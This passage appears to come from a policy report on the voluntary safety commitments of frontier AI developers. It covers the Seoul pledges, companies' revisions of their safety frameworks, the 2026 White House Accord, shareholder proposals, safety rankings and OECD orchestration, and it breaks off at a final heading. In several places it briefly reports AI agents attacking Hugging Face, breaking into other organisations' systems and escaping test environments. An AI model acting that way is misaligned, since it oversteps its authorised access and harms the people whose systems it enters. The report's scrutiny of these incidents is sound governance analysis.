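### The promise made at Seoul

The second pledge was narrower and stronger. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more signed later. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* gives the total as 20. Seven of the ten frontier developers signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai (then Zhipu). Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not.

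There was already reason for caution about such promises. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

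At Seoul, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents. The central promises work as follows:

1. The company assesses the severe risks of a model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
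2. It sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explains how it chose them.
3. It states how it will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. If it cannot, it undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The fourth promise is the strongest in any of the three pledges because it covers development as well as release and does not let companies weigh benefits against risks. None of the human rights instruments contains such a rule for a dangerous technology. But the companies set the thresholds, and governments might give advice "as appropriate". A company that wanted to avoid ever having to stop could set its threshold very high.

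The signatories also agreed that their approaches might "evolve", provided that they told the public and explained why. They left it unclear whether a company could use this clause to drop the fourth promise. Read literally, the clause allows this because it covers everything in the numbered paragraphs. That would leave very little of the commitment, so the better reading is that a company may change how it keeps risks below its thresholds but must still keep them there.

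### Who published a framework

The Seoul commitments were easier to check than the 2023 commitments because they had a deadline and a deliverable that anyone could look for. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, published its results within days of the deadline. Most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promises, according to a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

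More companies had complied by December 2025, when METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with frameworks and six without, including Mistral and Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The Seoul commitments probably changed what companies published. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, but the other nine frameworks came afterwards, several close to the deadline. No other pledge has comparable evidence of an effect. But the governments took no visible action against companies that missed the deadline. The only update noted on the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was to add names. The Global Compact, often criticised as toothless, at least removes members that fail to report.

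Signing is also a poor guide to a company's general standard. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI and Mistral, which had signed at Seoul, as well as to DeepSeek, which had not.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, compared the 12 frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria covering how a company finds, measures and reduces risks and how it organises itself to make decisions. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

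AI companies have had only a few years to develop such practices, so low scores are unsurprising. But a company that matched the best existing commitment among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so much of the shortfall in written commitments is a matter of choice. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than it writes.

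The lowest scores were on points that matter a great deal for catastrophic risk:

- Eight companies made no commitment to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified, and the other four scored 10 per cent.
- All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. They relied on words such as "severe" without saying what would count.
- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

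The signatories at Seoul had agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a company had crossed one of its own thresholds, but these thresholds were so vague that an outsider often could not tell.

Some companies also judge their risks relative to what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a threat. If another developer had already released a model that could help with the same attack, Meta could release its own without crossing that threshold. Each careless release would then make the next one easier to justify, even if every company followed its own framework.

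### How companies rewrote their frameworks

A framework is also easy to change. Stelling and colleagues compared the versions of two frameworks that changed while they were working.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (February and August 2025) | Outside experts would test its safeguards | It "may" give outside experts fuller versions of its publications |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It "may" notify law enforcement |
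| Google DeepMind (versions 2.0 and 3.0) | One threshold was a model that could, for example, double the 2020–2024 pace of AI research | The threshold is a "substantially" faster pace than in the past |
| Google DeepMind | No provision on competitors' risks | It may justify a release by how little risk it adds to competitors' models |

Neither company clearly explained these changes. They may have had good reasons, and their internal practice may not have changed. But giving reasons was the one condition the Seoul signatories had set for changing their approach, and both companies seem not to have met it.

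Anthropic's change was larger and better explained. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the model for much of what followed and included a promise to pause if the company's safeguards could not keep up with its models. With version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause regardless of what competitors did. It explained the change at length, arguing in essence that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones could set the pace. In an update to their study, Stelling and colleagues cite this as proof that companies can explain such changes.

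Anthropic therefore met the Seoul condition on transparency better than xAI or Google DeepMind did, but it moved further than they did from the promise not to develop a model it could not make safe. Its openness makes its conduct easier to criticise, and a company that quietly replaced "will" with "may" would have attracted much less attention. But knowing why Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause does not help anyone who relied on it.

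METR lists versions 3.1 and 3.2 of the policy in April 2026, 3.3 in May and then 3.4, making nine versions in about three years, whereas the UN has not changed the UNGPs since 2011. Some of the policy's revisions were probably improvements, since a document written for the models of 2023 would suit those of 2026 poorly.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Nvidia and the five American frontier developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier pledges, did not sign.

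The text runs to two pages. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. controls on its models during training and deployment, including controls to stop them hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
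3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Recent incidents clearly prompted the passage on hacking. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and by the time of the signing Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems and Meta had disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

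The audits and board committees would be a real change for some signatories. Stelling and colleagues had scored Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI at 10 per cent each for outside audits. OpenAI was the only frontier developer with a well-defined board committee on safety.

But an auditor can check whether controls are "operating as intended" without judging whether they are adequate, so a developer could pass with weak controls that worked as designed. Unlike the Seoul signatories, the companies did not promise to stop if they could not control a risk. The Accord concentrates on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and does not repeat the 2023 promises on bias, privacy and children.

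The government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law might later make sense.

Unlike the Bangladesh Accord, the White House Accord provides for neither published results nor arbitration. The auditor reports to the company's board, so the public may never learn what the auditor found. It is too soon to measure compliance, but the choice of auditors will be an early sign of how seriously the companies take the accord.

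### The pledges beside the older instruments

The table compares the pledges with the three human rights instruments. The Global Compact resembles the pledges most, and the OECD Guidelines least.

| | Pledges | UNGPs | OECD Guidelines | Global Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the norm? | A government and the companies it invited | Ruggie, after public consultation, with the Human Rights Council's endorsement | Governments | UN officials, drawing on four UN texts |
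| Whom does it cover? | Signatories | Every company | Multinationals operating in or from 52 states | Companies that join |
| How specific is it on AI? | It names tests, thresholds or audits | It does not mention AI | It has a technology chapter and separate AI guidance | It does not mention AI |
| Who may complain? | There is no procedure | There is no UN procedure, but companies should have their own | Anyone with an interest in the matter | Anyone, though the office makes no findings |
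| What happens on breach? | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | A published statement, sometimes with a determination | Removal, usually for not reporting |
| Who can change it? | The signatories, and each company can rewrite its own framework | The Human Rights Council | The adherent governments | The UN |

The pledges are clearly better on technical content. The UNGPs do not address whether a developer should test a new model's ability to copy itself, so anyone who thinks it should would have to argue from the right to life. The companies that signed the 2023 pledges agreed to run that test. The promise at Seoul to stop development is also much firmer than the OECD's suggestion that a company consider training a smaller model.

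That advantage is smaller than it looks, because signatories promised to have thresholds without agreeing where to set them. The older instruments do not specify where they should be either.

Human rights soft law covers more companies than the AI pledges do. DeepSeek made no commitments at Seoul or the White House, but it has a responsibility to respect human rights under the UNGPs, as will any frontier developer founded next year. This matters because a signatory to a pledge can always justify racing by pointing to a rival that did not sign. A norm that covers every company does not stop the rival, but it does give critics a standard to hold that rival to.

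The pledges differ most from human rights soft law in their treatment of victims. The UNGPs and the OECD Guidelines call for consultation and remedy. The Seoul signatories promised only to explain "how, if at all" they involve outsiders such as civil society and the public, so a company could keep that promise by stating that it involves none. None of the three pledges provides for remedy.

The human rights instruments also offer a way to deal with conflicts between promises. In 2023 the same companies committed to advancing privacy and protecting children. Encrypted messaging helps privacy but can make it harder to protect children, and the commitments contain no guidance on handling that conflict. The UNGPs do not settle it either, but BSR's test for balancing rights gives companies a starting point.

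Neither kind of norm has much force when a company breaks it. A National Contact Point can publish a finding, but this usually takes a long time. Researchers and campaigners monitor the pledges instead, and they can be much faster. The Midas Project reported on the Seoul commitments nine days after the deadline. However, these groups depend on what companies publish, and no government has to respond to their work. California has gone further by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

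The two kinds of norm could work together better than they do now. Google DeepMind removed the figures from one of its thresholds without clearly saying why, although Google had promised at Seoul to explain such changes. That promise has no complaints procedure, but a campaign group could complain to the British or American National Contact Point that removing the figures this way was poor due diligence under the OECD Guidelines. It could cite the Seoul promise as evidence of what Google had accepted as reasonable.

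## Investors, shareholder proposals and rankings as enforcers

No court can enforce the promises that frontier developers made at the AI Seoul Summit, but developers still need capital, customers and staff. If a developer breaks a promise, investors can ask it awkward questions, vote against its directors or sell its shares. Researchers can rank it last among its peers, and journalists and rivals may quote the ranking. Neither kind of pressure requires a government's help, but both are weak if the company doesn't need the people applying them.

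### What the OECD expects of investors

The OECD's AI guidance counts investors among the suppliers of inputs, so it expects them to carry out due diligence on the developers they fund. An investor with a small stake would normally be directly linked to harm the developer causes, so it should use its leverage but is not expected to provide remedy.

The OECD suggests that investors consider possible harm to people when they analyse a company, listen to those affected, and raise concerns with managers in private. They can also act with other investors, sign public pledges and file shareholder resolutions. If nothing else works, they can vote against directors or sell, where their mandates allow. The OECD also suggests that investors announce the sale. An unannounced sale may simply pass the shares to someone who cares less about the harm.

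The OECD thinks early-stage investors often have leverage because they help shape what a project becomes. Venture capital for AI grew from about $6.4 billion in 2012 to $147 billion in 2024. But most frontier developers are long past the early stage. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it priced its shares above the original range and they still opened 34 per cent higher, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). With demand this strong, investors who refused to buy on principle were easy to replace.

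In 2023 Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns shares in thousands of companies, asked boards to take responsibility for AI, explain how they use it and manage its risks. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, finds that shareholders of the big technology companies now ask about AI spending, training data and the environmental effects of data centres. Many of these questions concern the company's own prospects at least as much as other people's rights.

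### Proposals and votes from 2024 to 2026

Under American rules, a small shareholder can put a proposal to a vote at a listed company's annual meeting. Most proposals ask the board for a report, and the board may ignore a proposal even if it passes. The table shows some of the main requests about AI, with results from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) and Microsoft.

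| Company and year | Request | Votes in favour | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | Three proposals on risks from AI | All failed | Existing programmes and safeguards are enough |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Assess whether its due diligence stops customers from violating human rights with its AI and cloud services | 26.3% | Opposed |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records | 27.5% | Opposed |
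| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% (12.3% in 2025) | Existing governance is enough |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | Its AI Principles already reduce the risk |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the audit committee formally responsible for AI | 3.7% | The board has the expertise and a new risk committee |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, 2026 | Explain how they will meet climate goals despite AI's demand for energy | 18.4%, 7.4% and 6.9% | Existing climate reporting is enough |

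At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, average support for AI proposals fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026. The number of AI proposals reached double digits for the first time in 2026, so the later averages include more weak ones. A proposal at Amazon for an AI advisory council focused on workers received almost no support. Support also fell for shareholder proposals in general. According to Mayer Brown's *The 2026 Proxy Season Shareholder Proposal Trends* (2026), about 7 per cent of the shareholder proposals put to a vote at American companies in 2026 won a majority, half the share of the year before.

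None of the requests in the table concerns dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The 2026 meetings at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the 2027 meetings will be the first real test of whether such incidents change shareholders' votes.

The Microsoft proposal on due diligence is the closest to human rights soft law. The 2026 version, published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice organisation, calls the UNGPs the authoritative global framework for companies' human rights responsibilities. An order of Catholic sisters filed it with 55 other shareholders, who together hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The previous year's filers held about $80 million. Microsoft's board again recommended voting against it at the 8 December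 2026 meeting, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026).

A shareholder proposal can influence a company even if it fails. In early 2020 about 40 per cent of shareholder votes at Apple supported a request for a report on freedom of expression, after the company removed apps at the Chinese government's request. Later that year Apple published a human rights policy based on the UNGPs. The timing suggests the vote contributed, though Apple was also under pressure from campaigners and the press.

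At Alphabet, the request about the audit committee may have had less influence than it appears. The company created its risk and compliance committee in October 2025, months before the vote, and the committee met once that year. At Microsoft, press coverage brought a faster response than the shareholder vote. In September 2025 the company cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Shareholders had already filed their due diligence proposal but did not vote on it until December.

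### Alphabet's vote without the founders' shares

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control more than half of its votes through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Publicly traded Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class C shares carry none. The result on the training-data proposal is therefore weak evidence of what outside shareholders thought.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates their support in this way:

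1. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes, counting abstentions, of which 1.51 billion were in favour. That is 12.2 per cent.
2. The 835.8 million Class B shares carry 8.36 billion votes. Alphabet does not publish results by class, so the estimate assumes that all of them went against the proposal.
3. Without those votes, 4.01 billion remain.
4. The 1.51 billion votes in favour are about 38 per cent of that.

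This is the highest possible figure for Class A holders, given the published totals. If any Class B holders supported the proposal or did not vote, the share among Class A holders was lower. Either way, the proposal could not have passed against the Class B votes, because Class A shares carry only 41 per cent of the votes.

The same method gives an estimated 96 per cent outside support for a proposal to give every share one vote, compared with an official result of 31 per cent. Outside holders overwhelmingly wanted more power over the company, but most of them did not want this report on AI. Founder control prevents the AI proposals from passing, but it does not explain why outside support for them stayed below half.

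Founder control can also keep a proposal off later ballots. Under the current rules, a company can generally exclude a proposal that won less than 5 per cent in its last vote. The request about the audit committee officially got 3.7 per cent but an estimated 11.5 per cent among Class A holders, so Alphabet could exclude a repeat of the proposal largely because insiders had voted against it.

Microsoft and Amazon give every share one vote, so their shareholders could in theory outvote the board. Neither company is one of the ten frontier developers, but Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Amazon owns part of Anthropic, and both sell computing power to developers. Shareholders could ask both companies how they use that leverage, which is what the OECD expects of any investor in AI.

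### The American rule on proposals

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, has given shareholders the right to put proposals on a company's own ballot since 1942. A shareholder needs $2,000 to $25,000 of stock, depending on how long they have held it. A company that wanted to leave a proposal out used to ask whether the SEC's staff would object.

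In November 2025 the SEC staff largely stopped giving their view on companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals. Without that check, a company may be able to keep every proposal it challenges off the ballot. According to Glass Lewis, Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025, and four still reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. The staff stopped responding to requests altogether on 14 August 2026 (Keel, May and Pustulka, 2026, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*).

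The SEC (2026) went further on 16 September and proposed to abolish the rule, arguing that it exceeds the SEC's legal authority and intrudes on state law. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), a shareholder could still raise a proposal at a meeting but would generally have to pay to send it to other shareholders. The SEC also proposed to end the type of filing that the Microsoft campaigners used to publish their case in October.

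The public could comment on the SEC's proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8 until 20 November. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner thinks the SEC will probably adopt the change, because Republicans appointed all of its current commissioners, but says opponents may challenge it in court (*SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements*, 2026).

State law would then govern shareholder proposals. Lawyers in Delaware, where Alphabet and many other American companies are incorporated, have drafted a replacement that would allow at most three advisory proposals a year at the largest companies. According to Mayer Brown's *Shareholder Proposals, The Delaware Way* (2026), a shareholder filing alone would need $250,000 of stock, and the places would go to the filers with the largest holdings. Alphabet had ten proposals in 2026. Small religious investors,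 who have filed some of the most persistent proposals on human rights, would struggle to qualify without richer partners.

Companies can choose to keep the old arrangement. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027, according to Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*. This is useful, but the right then depends on the goodwill of the company that shareholders want to question.

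### Anthropic, OpenAI and control by insiders

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI was still private in December. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, so they can defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports. Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company, elect four of the seven directors.

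Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its board must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit (Vonk 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so a person harmed by Claude could not use this route. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue generally need to own at least $2 million of stock between them.

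OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation when it reorganised in October 2025. Its non-profit foundation appoints the directors. On questions of safety and security, an agreement with Delaware's attorney general requires them to put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns. A stock market listing would not automatically change either arrangement.

These structures limit investors who want more caution as much as those who want more speed. After the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His control of the votes would help him keep that promise, but it also means outside shareholders have no vote that could make him keep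 it.

Money also influences developers in ways other than shareholder votes. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. Commitments this large give a company a strong reason to keep releasing models, regardless of who elects its directors.

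### Three rankings

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best-known ranking of frontier developers. Its staff gather evidence from public documents and a company questionnaire, and independent experts then grade the companies from A to F. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

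| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Z.ai | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not assessed | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not assessed | Not assessed | D− |

Most grades rose over that year, but no developer got better than a D for existential safety in either 2025 edition. In the latest edition, from summer 2026, the experts gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the newly added Mistral. The risk of a bad grade evidently did not stop the largest companies from weakening the commitments that Axios reported on that year.

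SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only how developers manage risk, and a company's score depends heavily on what it has put in writing. In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, no company did better than "weak". Its researchers also produced Stelling and colleagues' comparison of 12 safety frameworks.

Ranking Digital Rights, which began at the American think tank New America, is the ranking most closely connected to the UNGPs. Since 2015 it has scored technology and telecoms companies on what they disclose about privacy and freedom of expression, and in 2020 it added questions about algorithms. It has covered Google, Meta and Alibaba. Its 2022 ranking of the biggest platforms did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and no company in it earned a passing score. Like the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, Ranking Digital Rights relies on companies' own publications.

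Investors can use rankings to decide which companies to question. In 2022 a coalition of investors began approaching 44 companies without published AI principles, which it had identified from a World Benchmarking Alliance ranking of 150 technology companies. By 2023 another 14 companies in the ranking had announced principles, bringing the total to 47. The OECD thinks the investors helped, which is plausible, but publishing principles is one of the easiest steps a company can take.

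### Do rankings change conduct in other industries?

The Access to Medicine Index has ranked 20 of the world's largest drug companies since 2008, usually every two years, on what they do to get medicines to people in poorer countries. A Dutch foundation produces it with funding from the British and Dutch governments and the Gates Foundation, among others. Companies compete for the top places and advertise their rankings when they get them.

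By the 2021 edition of the Access to Medicine Index, eight of the 20 companies it ranked had a process for planning, during the development of every product, how people in poorer countries would get it. Such planning had been rare. The ranking may not have caused the change, because governments, campaigners and global health funds were also pressing the industry, and there is no comparison group of similar unranked companies. The foundation that publishes the index has also continued to find that companies neglect the poorest countries. AI developers could similarly plan safeguards before training a model.

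In a 2016 study of how the index works, Afshin Mehrpouya and Rita Samiolo described the effort its analysts put into finding differences between companies. A ranking in which every company tied would give none of them a reason to compete. Ranking companies against each other is a problem for AI, because a developer can come first among ten while its safeguards remain inadequate.

The strongest evidence that ratings change company behavior comes from pollution. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel found in 2010 that companies that received poor environmental ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The ratings came from the same firm whose data Berliner and Prakash used to study the Global Compact. The improvement was mostly in highly regulated industries and at companies that still had cheap ways to improve.

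Chatterji and Toffel could measure the effect because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government. Frontier developers file no comparable figures on how often their models help with dangerous requests or escape their test environments. Researchers can see whether a developer improved its documents after a bad grade, but they have much less evidence of whether its models became safer.

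### Judgement, disclosure and speed

A company with a bad grade can object that the graders were biased. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for much tighter control of AI and organised a public call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, so its choice of indicators reflects a view that some companies do not share. Graders can also reasonably disagree because they assess different things. In 2025, SaferAI, which scores risk management, put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute's experts, who cover a wider range of conduct, put Google DeepMind well ahead.

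This objection is only partly persuasive. Both groups ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and both publish their criteria, so a company can show where it thinks they went wrong. Graders could make their results harder to dismiss by publishing how much the experts disagreed and inviting some experts who are less worried about extreme risks.

Rankings' reliance on disclosure is a more serious problem. A developer can raise its score by writing a better policy, and a developer that never looks for failures has none to report. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A ranking that counted incidents would lower their scores for disclosing the break-ins, while one that rewarded only disclosure would do little to penalise the break-ins themselves. The institute reduces the problem by including some outside tests of how models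 behave. More such tests would help, particularly of unreleased models, but testing those requires the developers' cooperation.

Investors also have a reason to prefer fast releases. A developer that delays a model loses revenue at once, while the harm it avoids would mostly have fallen on other people. Some of Anthropic's largest backers also profit when developers buy more chips or computing power. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Alphabet and the chip maker TSMC, which all sell these to the industry, joined a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic's shares alongside the listing.

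Pension funds and index funds are the best candidates for the opposite role. They own small stakes in almost every large company, so a catastrophe that damaged the whole economy would cost them far more than one developer's delay. That gives them a financial reason to care about harm that a single company could ignore. But their managers usually compete on fees and matching the market, and have little to gain from a public fight with a board. The Norwegian fund, a partial exception, voted in 2025 for the Microsoft proposal on data centres in countries with poor human rights records.

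These funds will have one more opportunity if OpenAI lists in 2027. A company needs investors more before a listing than after it, and the funds could ask OpenAI to commit to publishing its auditors' findings as a condition of buying shares. They would have to ask together, since OpenAI could easily do without any one of them.

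## International organisations steering private regulation

Pension funds, ranking groups and campaigners press AI developers on their own initiative, often with little money and no access to the models. Like them, an international organisation cannot give a developer orders, but it can help such private bodies and influence how they work. Political scientists call this orchestration.

Abbott and Snidal (2010, first published 2009), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, described the voluntary schemes that companies, campaign groups and unions had set up because treaties had failed to regulate international business adequately. They thought governments and international organisations were doing far too little to support the best of these schemes. A government can use its authority, for example by buying only timber that a particular scheme has certified,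 but an international organisation usually has to rely on money, advice and public approval.

### Enlisting a private body instead of commanding it

*Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) describes how an orchestrator finds an intermediary that already has similar goals and agrees to help it change the behaviour of a third party, the target. If the OECD supported a non-profit that tests AI models, the OECD would be the orchestrator, the non-profit the intermediary and the developers the targets.

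Orchestrators can support intermediaries with material help such as funding, or with guidance, formal approval or political backing. They gain some influence by deciding whom to help and on what conditions. But if an intermediary loses interest, the orchestrator can do little except stop helping.

| Mode | Who deals with the companies? | What can the governing body do when it is unhappy? | Example |
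|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A government or its regulator | Fine or prosecute the company | The Dutch data protection authority's fine on Uber |
| Delegation | An agent with authority from the governing body | Take the authority back | A city that hires a private firm to run its water supply |
| Self-regulation | The companies themselves | No outside body is in charge | The electronics industry's code for its suppliers |
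| Orchestration | An independent body that shares the goal | Withdraw its support | The OECD's work with the auditors of smelters |

Delegation and orchestration can be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, a defence ministry could in principle cancel its contract with a weapons supplier, but if no other firm can do the work, the ministry has to persuade the supplier to cooperate.

### When orchestration is likely to work

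Much of Abbott and colleagues' article explains why governing bodies choose orchestration. They tend to do so when they lack the power to command, or when a formal scheme would need the approval of members who might refuse. The article also implies three conditions for success:

1. Outside bodies that share the goal exist, and the orchestrator can tell which ones they are.
2. They are competent, or support can make them so.
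3. The task does not expose them to heavy losses.

The second condition failed in Kosovo after the war. Foreign donors backed multi-ethnic groups that sincerely wanted reconciliation, but both ethnic communities despised these groups for refusing to take sides. Renaissance Italy illustrates the third condition, as its cities relied on mercenary captains who had good reason to avoid a battle that might kill them.

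The World Health Organization (WHO) has had better results in tracking disease outbreaks. It worked with new networks that spread outbreak news online, although some governments wanted to keep control of that information. Governments formally accepted the networks after they proved useful during the SARS epidemic. *WHO orchestrates?* (Hanrieder 2015) found that the WHO has been much less successful in health aid, where it is not the obvious leader and where governments have tightened their control through contracts for particular projects. This suggests a fourth condition, that others accept the orchestrator's lead and its member states leave it room to act.

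Support can also backfire, as when European governments helped their domestic banks to grow after 1992 and many of the largest later lobbied to move banking supervision from national to European level. *The Spectrum of International Institutions*, a book on Abbott and Snidal's work, describes a related problem, the "Governor's Dilemma", in which a governing body has to trade off its control over intermediaries against their competence.

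If the intermediaries are willing but incapable, orchestration can become a pretence of governing, and critics accuse the Global Compact of this. Abbott and colleagues add, fairly, that where nobody can delegate or regulate, orchestration should be compared with no governance at all.

### The OECD's minerals guidance

The OECD's work on minerals is one of the clearest examples involving companies. Armed groups in eastern Congo had long profited from mines that produce tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which are used in electronics. In May 2011 the OECD governments adopted guidance for companies that buy these minerals. Under the guidance, a company should set up management systems, identify and respond to risks in its supply chain, have independent auditors check the smelters and refiners, and report every year.

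The electronics industry supplied the auditors. Its association, now the Responsible Business Alliance, had started a smelter programme with a group of telecoms companies while the OECD was still drafting, and later brought it into line with the guidance. The programme works roughly as follows:

1. A phone maker asks its suppliers which smelters their metal comes from.
2. An auditor visits a smelter and compares its purchases, stocks and documents of origin.
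3. The programme publishes the names of the smelters that pass.
4. Phone makers press the others to join, or stop buying from them.

More than 200 smelters and refiners have passed. The OECD ran a regular forum for governments, companies and campaigners, and in 2018 it published an assessment of five industry programmes against its guidance. The programmes' written rules matched the guidance better than their practice did.

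Governments then gave companies a stronger reason to take part. In 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required listed companies to report on minerals from Congo and its neighbours. The SEC's 2012 rule required companies to follow a recognised due diligence framework and named the OECD's guidance as one that qualified. An EU regulation that has applied to importers since 2021 also refers to the guidance, and a Chinese industry chamber modelled its guidelines on it in 2015. The OECD could not have passed these laws itself, so its non-binding guidance owed much of its reach to governments.

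Even with legal backing, companies struggled to trace their minerals. Yong Kim and Gerald Davis studied the first reports under the American rule and found that almost 80 per cent of companies could not say which country their minerals came from. Only 1 per cent could say with confidence that their products were free of conflict minerals.

### What happened in eastern Congo

Studies of the American law's effect on violence are more discouraging. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim found in 2017 that the law had increased looting of civilians and shifted fighting towards gold mines, where the new controls had little effect. In 2018 Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt estimated that in a territory with an average number of gold mines, the law had increased battles by 44 per cent, looting by 51 per cent and violence against civilians by 28 per cent. Parker and two other colleagues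 also found more infant deaths in villages near the mines that the law targeted, probably because families had lost income. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no empirical evidence that the SEC's rule had reduced violence.

These results cannot be attributed to the OECD's guidance alone, because the studies mainly tried to measure the effect of the American law, and Congo's president had also banned small-scale mining in the region for six months from September 2010. The OECD advised companies to leave at once only over the worst abuses and otherwise to work with their suppliers on improvements. Many buyers instead took the simpler course of avoiding the region altogether.

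Conditions at the mines improved somewhat. IPIS, a Belgian research group that sends surveyors to the mines, reported in 2016 that about four-fifths of the tin, tantalum and tungsten miners in its survey worked without interference from armed groups, but most gold miners did not. Gold is easy to smuggle because it is worth so much for its weight. The gains in the other minerals were fragile. In 2024 the rebel group M23 seized the large tantalum mines at Rubaya, and UN experts reported that it was sending the ore to Rwanda, where traders mixed it with local production.

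The OECD and its partners therefore changed the behaviour of smelters and electronics companies much more than they changed life in eastern Congo. A similar scheme for AI might make the largest developers more careful while people with bad intentions switched to a model from a developer outside it, just as the fighting in Congo moved to gold mines.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

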